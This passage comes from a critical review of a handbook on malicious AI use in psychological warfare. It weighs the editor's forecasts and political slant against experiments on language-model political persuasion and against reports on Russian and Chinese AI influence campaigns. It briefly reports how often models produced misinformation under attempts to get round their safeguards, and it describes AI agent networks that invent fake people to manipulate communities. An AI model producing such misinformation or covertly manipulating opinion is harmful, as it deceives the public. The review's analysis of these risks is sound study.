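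A larger sample chosen the same way wouldn't measure the risk either. People who study a danger for a living are more likely than others to think it serious, and Pashentsev recruited from the small circle of people who already thought so. "Strongly" and "noticeably" have no agreed meaning, so nobody can check in 2030 whether the ten or the nine were right. The questions also asked how much the threat was increasing, with no option for a decrease. In his summary of the first survey, Pashentsev partly attributed the experts' disagreements to a "limited statistical base". A count of incidents, with some estimate of the harm they did, would have been more useful than another opinion survey.

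### Testing the forecasts

Pashentsev's most testable claims are in a list of the advantages that AI gives to psychological warfare. The 2021 version had eight, of which he thought two already existed: AI could produce more information and spread it faster. In the later version, which he repeated in his 2024 essay for the Russian International Affairs Council, there are nine. He judged that six had been achieved:

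- the amount of information
- the speed of producing and spreading it
- new ways to obtain and process data
- prediction
- help with decisions
- new ways to educate people

Two, the credibility of generated content and its intellectual and emotional force, had "not yet been practically implemented", though he expected both in the foreseeable future. The ninth was a higher level of thinking, through general or strong AI or through merging people with machines, and he thought it might need a scientific breakthrough. In 2021 he called the assessment "qualitative and rather approximate".

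Later experiments have made his verdict on credibility and force outdated, at least for conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by almost 12 points in about nine minutes. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

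The way the models persuaded people fits the handbook's account less well. Pashentsev predicted "highly personalized" manipulation in a 2024 essay, but giving a model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average. Instructions to use moral reframing, or the sympathetic conversational style of doorstep canvassers, did worse than just telling the model to be persuasive. Telling it to supply facts and evidence worked best. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Extra training raised the effect of a small open model from about six points to nine, level with a much larger commercial one. This supports one of the main concerns in the handbook, that groups with little money will get effective tools.

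Changing someone's opinion does not mean they will act on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments on 14,779 British adults. An AI model tried to persuade participants to sign a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare, using their own name and email address. These participants were more likely to sign than people who had chatted to an AI about something neutral, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. All eight strategies in the second experiment increased signing, including appeals to emotion, and supplying facts about the issue was the least effective.

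The conversations that changed the most minds did not produce the most signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Mantello, Ho and Podoletz fear a bot that finds sympathisers and gets them to act, and this result is uncomfortably close to that. But signing a petition takes little effort, and we can't tell from the experiments whether the same approach would work for anything dangerous. The participants were also paid to talk to an AI. Outside a survey, a campaign would first have to get people's attention, and Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that this is the main obstacle, more than the choice of technique.

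Comparisons with human persuasion have given mixed results. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports an experiment in which some participants talked to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others watched a campaign advertisement lasting 30 to 60 seconds. Across three issues, the persuasive effects differed by 0.001 percentage points, in favour of the advertisement. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment from August 2025 in which all four models tested were more persuasive on immigration than the human comparison condition. A chatbot that only matches a short advertisement could still be useful to a propagandist, because it is cheap and can run continuously, but it wouldn't amount to control over anyone's mind.

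*Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026), a report from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, deals with the missing step of getting an audience. It describes a network of AI agents that finds a receptive community, invents people to join it, writes and publishes their posts, and adjusts to the response. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia also tested whether eight models would produce misinformation when users tried to get round the models' safeguards. Claude-4-Sonnet did so for 5.75% of prompts, GPT-5 for 17%, and an open model with its safety training removed for 80%. This suggests that a determined group could get the text it needed.

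Their evidence of impact is much weaker. They describe a seven-day campaign of false claims about heart medication, run by AI agents, which supposedly reached more than 85,000 people, led 347 real users to repeat its claims and raised searches for "natural heart supplements" by 35%. They don't explain how they ran the campaign, how they measured the results or how searches would have changed without it. They call the account a "walkthrough" that "illustrates" the system, yet present its results as a demonstrated capability. If the campaign took place, they exposed anxious patients to false medical advice, and the report doesn't discuss the ethics of that. Until they publish a method, the campaign is best treated as another imagined scenario. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia are also advocates, since they want Western governments to build similar systems for use against adversaries.

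The experiments measured persuasion among people who were paid to listen, and the StratCom report makes claims about reach without showing how anyone measured it. Neither shows whether AI has changed the result of an election. Bakir and McStay thought in 2021 that such an effect was "not yet proven" and might never be, because it is hard to separate the reasons someone votes a certain way, or votes at all. They added that knowing about attempts at manipulation might be enough to make people distrust an election, even if the attempts failed. If they are right, exaggerated warnings about AI could do some of the damage that the handbook is meant to prevent.

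## The book's view of world politics

Governments often accuse one another of running the kinds of campaign the handbook describes, so a book on the subject has to reflect some view of who is behind them. The handbook's view is clearest in Part III, where Pashentsev placed ten of the 25 chapters.

| Chapter | Subject | Authors | Angle, judging by title or abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Brazil, India, Russia, South Africa | Pashentsev, Bazarkina | Threats to the four countries and their governments' responses |
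| 13 | China | Bazarkina, Mikhalevich, Pashentsev, Matyashova | Threats and current practice |
| 14 | United States and China | Cai, Zhang | Loss of trust between the two powers |
| 15 | India | Gupta, Guglani | Scenarios |
| 16 | Japan | Bazarkina, Kolotaev, Pashentsev, Matyashova | Current and possible threats |
| 17 | European Union | Thomann | Geopolitical competition and the EU's response |
| 18 | Germany | Matyashova | Growing social and political disputes |
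| 19 | United States and Russia | Samoilenko, Suvorova | Deepfakes in deception campaigns |
| 20 | Latin America | Pashentsev, Bazarkina | Common problems and prospects |
| 21 | Middle East | Romanovski | Worsening political and social turbulence |

Japan and Germany each have a chapter. Russia shares one with Brazil, India and South Africa, and another with the United States. Ukraine has none, although the book came out more than fifteen months after Russia's full-scale invasion. Timing may explain part of this. Samoilenko and Suvorova cite no news reports from after 2021, so they probably wrote most of their chapter before the invasion.

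In the BRICS chapter, Pashentsev and Bazarkina discuss faked videos and election interference by bots. According to their abstract, the threats are growing because of poor technical knowledge, cybercrime, unemployment and psychological warfare between states. They hope that the BRICS countries' arrangements for sharing information will lead to a common policy. In the abstract, they describe Russia as a country under threat whose government is responding, and they don't suggest that a BRICS government might run such campaigns itself.

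Scholars from outside the editor's circle wrote the chapter on trust between the US and China. In *Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence, Uncertainty, and U.S.-China Strategic Mutual Trust*, Cai and Zhang (2023) describe a security dilemma, in which each country's precautions look to the other like preparations for attack. Both governments treated AI as central to their rivalry but held no sustained talks about its effect on national security. In their introduction, Cai and Zhang put most of the blame on Washington, for extending its talk of a "China Threat" to AI and for holding back Chinese companies. They quote the US Defense Department's fears about Chinese AI, but the introduction does not say what Beijing did to cause them. The chapter is still useful because it gives two Chinese scholars' explanation of why trust collapsed.

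### Pashentsev on NATO and Ukraine

In a column about his December 2022 survey report, Pashentsev wrote that "NATO's aggressive advance to the East" had provoked a massive conflict in Ukraine that could grow into a world war. He left out Russia's decision to invade. His explanation is close to the Russian government's, and he teaches at an academy of the Foreign Ministry, which has to defend that explanation abroad.

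The column also covers the use of AI in war, mostly by Ukraine. Clearview AI, an American company, gave Ukraine software that compares faces with 20 billion images from public networks to identify the dead and possible spies. Another American company, Primer, supplied a program that transcribes and translates Russian soldiers' conversations. Pashentsev adds that Russia "has not been slow to respond", and mentions a Defence Ministry department that was using experience from the war to improve weapons. He regrets the arms race in general but does not criticise Russia's part in it.

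Pashentsev's introduction to the 2024 BRICS report has a similar slant. It contrasts aggressive military blocs, which he says have led the world into destructive wars, with associations such as BRICS that want a different world order. The contrast is strange, because Russia, a founding member of BRICS, had invaded Ukraine two years earlier.

But Pashentsev's politics are only partly his government's. He writes at least as angrily about the very rich, and he sees malicious AI as part of a struggle to redistribute the world's assets to a "very narrow circle of superrich". In the column he warns that AI could become the tool of "high-tech undemocratic dictatorships", a phrase that could apply to many countries, including his own. He also says there that the world situation is getting worse because of deep social problems, not because of who is in power.

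State grants paid for some of the group's research. Besides the Russian-Vietnamese project on Northeast Asia, Bazarkina and Pashentsev had worked since 2018 on a large grant-funded project on "ensuring information security of the Russian Federation". The grants show that the group was studying a problem the Russian state wanted studied, with Russia as the country to be protected. Governments everywhere pay for academic research, so the grants don't prove that an official chose the conclusions.

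The other authors don't necessarily share Pashentsev's opinions. Thomann, who warned of a "unipolar world" in the 2021 survey, seems to share some of them. Samoilenko works at an American university and chose a subject that fits poorly with those opinions. It is harder to tell what the authors in Russia think, because since March 2022 Russian law has punished people who publicly "discredit" the armed forces. Their silence about the invasion may reflect agreement, caution or just a different research topic.

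### Russia and China as targets

Bazarkina and Pashentsev covered Russia at greater length in the 2024 BRICS report. According to the Russian International Affairs Council, ten researchers from three countries prepared that report. Much of the Russia chapter is about ordinary crime. The communications regulator removed or blocked more than 7,200 phishing sites in the first three months of 2023, up from no more than 2,000 in the same period of 2022. In 2021 fraudsters made a deepfake advertisement in which the banker Oleg Tinkov seemed to offer bonuses to investors. During the pandemic, attackers used the chatbot on the government's public services website to deny that the coronavirus existed and to threaten vaccinated people with death.

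In the most serious case, on 5 June 2023, radio and television stations in some Russian regions broadcast a faked address in which Vladimir Putin seemed to announce mobilisation and martial law in three regions. People living near a war had good reason to take such an order seriously. The fake clearly belongs at the third level of the handbook's classification, which covers uses of AI aimed mainly at people's minds.

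Russia is again the target in Bazarkina and Pashentsev's discussion of international politics. They object to Google's 2017 decision to rank the state-owned outlets RT and Sputnik lower in search results, and treat it as a malicious use of AI carried out in the open. They also discuss two advertisements that RepresentUs, an American campaign group, made before the 2020 US election. In these, deepfakes of Putin and Kim Jong-un told Americans that nobody needed to interfere in their elections because Americans would destroy their own democracy.

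By contrast, Bazarkina and Pashentsev don't attribute any campaign abroad to the Russian state. They mention Russian interference in the 2016 US election only as an allegation by American intelligence agencies, and don't discuss whether it was true. They note that the allegation led Twitter to ban advertisements from RT and Sputnik, and they end the chapter by accusing the United States and its allies of "active hybrid warfare against Russia".

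The imbalance is clear in how Bazarkina and Pashentsev use their own classification. They place the RepresentUs advertisements at the third level because the advertisements reinforced a stereotype of Russia's leader, even though RepresentUs told viewers that the footage was fake and wanted them to check their voter registration. American agencies accused Russia of hacking the Democratic Party and spreading false news to change an election result. Bazarkina and Pashentsev don't classify this alleged campaign, although it would fit the third level much better than an advertisement with a disclaimer if AI played any part in it.

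The chapter also treats some domestic criticism as a matter of security. When Moscow got a special legal regime for testing AI in 2020, one Russian outlet compared it to a Chinese-style electronic concentration camp. Bazarkina and Pashentsev discuss the comparison in their treatment of false images of AI and conclude that the authorities should inform citizens better. They also recognise that companies could abuse personal data and that Russia needs adequate legislation. But whether a city should use AI to watch its residents is a political question, and better information won't necessarily settle it.

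They treated China in much the same way in a 2020 article on BRICS. When the financier George Soros warned that AI could help the Chinese government consolidate totalitarian control, they described his accusation as a possible first-level threat, or false image of AI. They did not examine whether the government was in fact using AI in this way. They also described a chatbot that the Chinese company Tencent withdrew in 2017 after a user praised the Communist Party and the bot asked whether such a "corrupt and incompetent" regime could last. They saw this as a threat to psychological security, possibly from the people who had trained the bot, though a Chinese dissident might think the bot's reply was fair.

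Members of the group wrote about China again in a 2024 article, *Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence and Challenges to Psychological Security in China*. According to its abstract, the article covers threats to China and the government's response to them, so it again presents the state as a protector.

### American and Russian deception

Samoilenko and Suvorova's chapter is the clearest exception to this pattern. They examine deepfakes in the psychological warfare between the United States and Russia, alongside trolling, pranks, doctored images and computational propaganda (the use of algorithms and automated accounts to spread political messages). They write in their abstract that people have used deepfakes to fight for power, ruin reputations and attack opposition movements, and they mention pornographic fakes of investigative journalists.

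Much of what they cite is about Russian conduct. They cite a 2014 magazine article called "The Kremlin's Troll Army", news reports about Russians targeting American voters again in 2020, Stanford research on Russia-linked influence operations in Africa, and a *Guardian* investigation of a UN expert's links to Yevgeny Prigozhin, the businessman behind Russia's best-known troll farm. For the United States, they cite coverage of videos slowed down to make the politician Nancy Pelosi seem drunk, and of another edited video of her that Donald Trump shared.

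Two of the references give conflicting accounts of a famous alleged deepfake attack. In April 2021 the Russian news site Meduza reported that pranksters had fooled Latvian politicians by using deepfake video to pose as Leonid Volkov, an ally of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Eight days later *The Verge* reported that the pranksters said they had used a look-alike instead of a deepfake.

Samoilenko and Suvorova examined Russia as a source of deception, and Pashentsev published the result. A list of references can't show what they concluded, or whether they thought the two countries were equally at fault.

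### A European account of Russian and Chinese campaigns

Hanhijärvi's *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (2026) is a good starting point for the cases that Bazarkina and Pashentsev leave out. It examines how Russia and China have built AI into their efforts to manipulate opinion abroad. Its publisher, the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats (Hybrid CoE) in Helsinki, exists to improve the security of its 35 participating states, the EU and NATO, so it has a side in these disputes, as Pashentsev's academy does.

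| Campaign or company | Who Hanhijärvi links it to | How it has used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Social Design Agency, a pro-Kremlin contractor | Videos of fake experts on Ukraine, and imitations of real news organisations |
| CopyCop | A Russian network that includes John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive | Fake journalists and rewritten articles for hundreds of false news sites |
| Pravda network | A pro-Russian network of more than 200 websites | Thousands of articles a day, probably meant for chatbots and search engines more than for people |
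| Spamouflage | China's Ministry of Public Security | Artificial newsreaders attacking Taiwanese officials, and fake American voters in 2022 and 2024 |
| GoLaxy | A Chinese company close to the security services and the army | Tracking individual users' opinions and writing messages to suit them, in operations aimed at Taiwan and Hong Kong |

The Pravda network is the most unusual case. Its articles don't appeal to human readers, but Wikipedia pages and chatbots have cited its websites, so its claims can reach people who would never visit the sites. Hanhijärvi accepts that it is hard to prove the network planned this.

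The paper is more restrained than its publisher's mission might suggest. Hanhijärvi finds that most of the AI-assisted campaigns from both countries attracted few real users, and that AI has so far only added to older methods. One pro-Chinese group of more than 30 YouTube accounts drew over 120 million views, although views aren't evidence of persuasion. Russia lacks the money and computer chips to match China's AI industry, so its operators mostly use publicly available tools, including Western ones. According to leaked documents, Russian contractors count Western media coverage as a measure of success, so alarmed reporting can help them even when few people saw the campaign itself.

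Hanhijärvi worked from published sources and a workshop with five outside specialists from European institutions, and stopped collecting evidence in September 2025. Many of the cases come from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, which can see how suspicious accounts behave, or from security companies and the French government. The companies choose which cases to publish, and outsiders can't easily check their findings. Hanhijärvi's warnings also go further than her evidence on reach. She writes that the volume and aggressiveness of Russian campaigns give them "considerable potential" to influence other societies, but doesn't estimate how much influence they have had.

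The choice of countries matters most. Hanhijärvi defines information manipulation as a coordinated campaign that spreads false or distorted information with the political intention to cause harm. A Western government or whoever faked Putin's declaration of martial law could run such a campaign, but the paper covers only Russian and Chinese operations. This limit is reasonable for a short paper, but a reader who relied on it alone would get a one-sided picture of who manipulates whom, as would a reader of Bazarkina and Pashentsev's Russia chapter.

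The two accounts overlap little, as their treatment of RT shows. Bazarkina and Pashentsev describe RT as a news organisation that American companies have tried to hide. Hanhijärvi, citing an FBI advisory from July 2024, reports that RT used AI-enhanced software to spread disinformation at scale. Both could be true, since a search engine can treat an outlet unfairly while the outlet runs covert accounts. Pashentsev also sees BRICS cooperation on AI as a hope for mankind, while Hanhijärvi lists it among the risks for European policymakers. Research MUAI is still pursuing that hope, and its *Information letter* announced a Moscow conference on BRICS strategic communication for October 2025.

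Some Western scholars also think European officials focus too much on foreign enemies. Lahmann (2024) argues in *European Security and the Threat of ‘Cognitive Warfare’* that talk of outside attacks on the information environment, and of AI as the cure, turns a mainly internal social problem into a security matter. His criticism applies equally to Moscow, since Google's search rankings don't explain why some Russians distrust their government's use of AI.

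### Two ways of reading the book

The best argument for the handbook is that it covers places and worries that get little attention in research like Hanhijärvi's. In India, for example, the governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) used AI before the Delhi election of February 2020 to make its own local leader appear to speak Haryanvi and English, and sent the videos to about 5,800 WhatsApp groups. Party officials were pleased until someone sent them another video of him with altered words. A study of foreign interference would miss this case because no foreign power was involved.

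Attitudes to AI differ between regions too. The 2024 report cites a KPMG survey of more than 17,000 people in 17 countries, which found that between 56% and 75% of people in Brazil, India, China and South Africa trusted AI systems, compared with 16% in Finland. Trusting users may be easier for fraudsters and propagandists to deceive. In another survey, 42% of South African employees said they could tell a deepfake from a real image, but only 21% could do so in a test. A theory developed only in Europe and North America might not suit these countries.

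The book's supporters can also argue that Western companies have real power over what people read. Google's rankings affect which news outlets people find, whatever one thinks of RT. Facial recognition built from billions of public photographs raises privacy questions even when an army uses it to defend its own country. Both subjects deserve discussion, though Hanhijärvi had no reason to cover them.

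The case against the book is that its editor, who wrote or co-wrote 11 of its 25 chapters, has a stake in one of the main disputes it covers. His definition doesn't specify who counts as antisocial, so he has to decide for himself. In the 2024 Russia chapter, he and Bazarkina named Google and an American campaign group as antisocial and left out the Russian state. Most of Hanhijärvi's cases became public after the handbook appeared, so the book can't fairly be blamed for missing them. But Samoilenko and Suvorova did find reporting on Russian troll farms, which goes back to at least 2014.

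Both readings are partly right, about different chapters. The chapters on India, Latin America and the Middle East support the first, at least in what they cover. Cai and Zhang's chapter also supports it, as a statement of how two Chinese specialists see the United States. The BRICS chapter supports both readings, because it includes Brazil and South Africa but its abstract presents governments only as defenders. Its authors' later work on Russia is the strongest evidence of bias. The China chapter probably has the same weakness, because Bazarkina and Pashentsev are two of its four authors. Samoilenko and Suvorova's chapter is the best evidence against dismissing the whole book as a Russian government view.

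The chapters on the EU and Germany are the main test of the book's view of world politics, because Russian campaigns have targeted both. An account of European psychological security that left out those campaigns would be badly incomplete. Judging by their titles, Thomann's chapter concerns competition between powers and Matyashova's concerns Germany's internal disputes. Either could discuss Russia as a cause.
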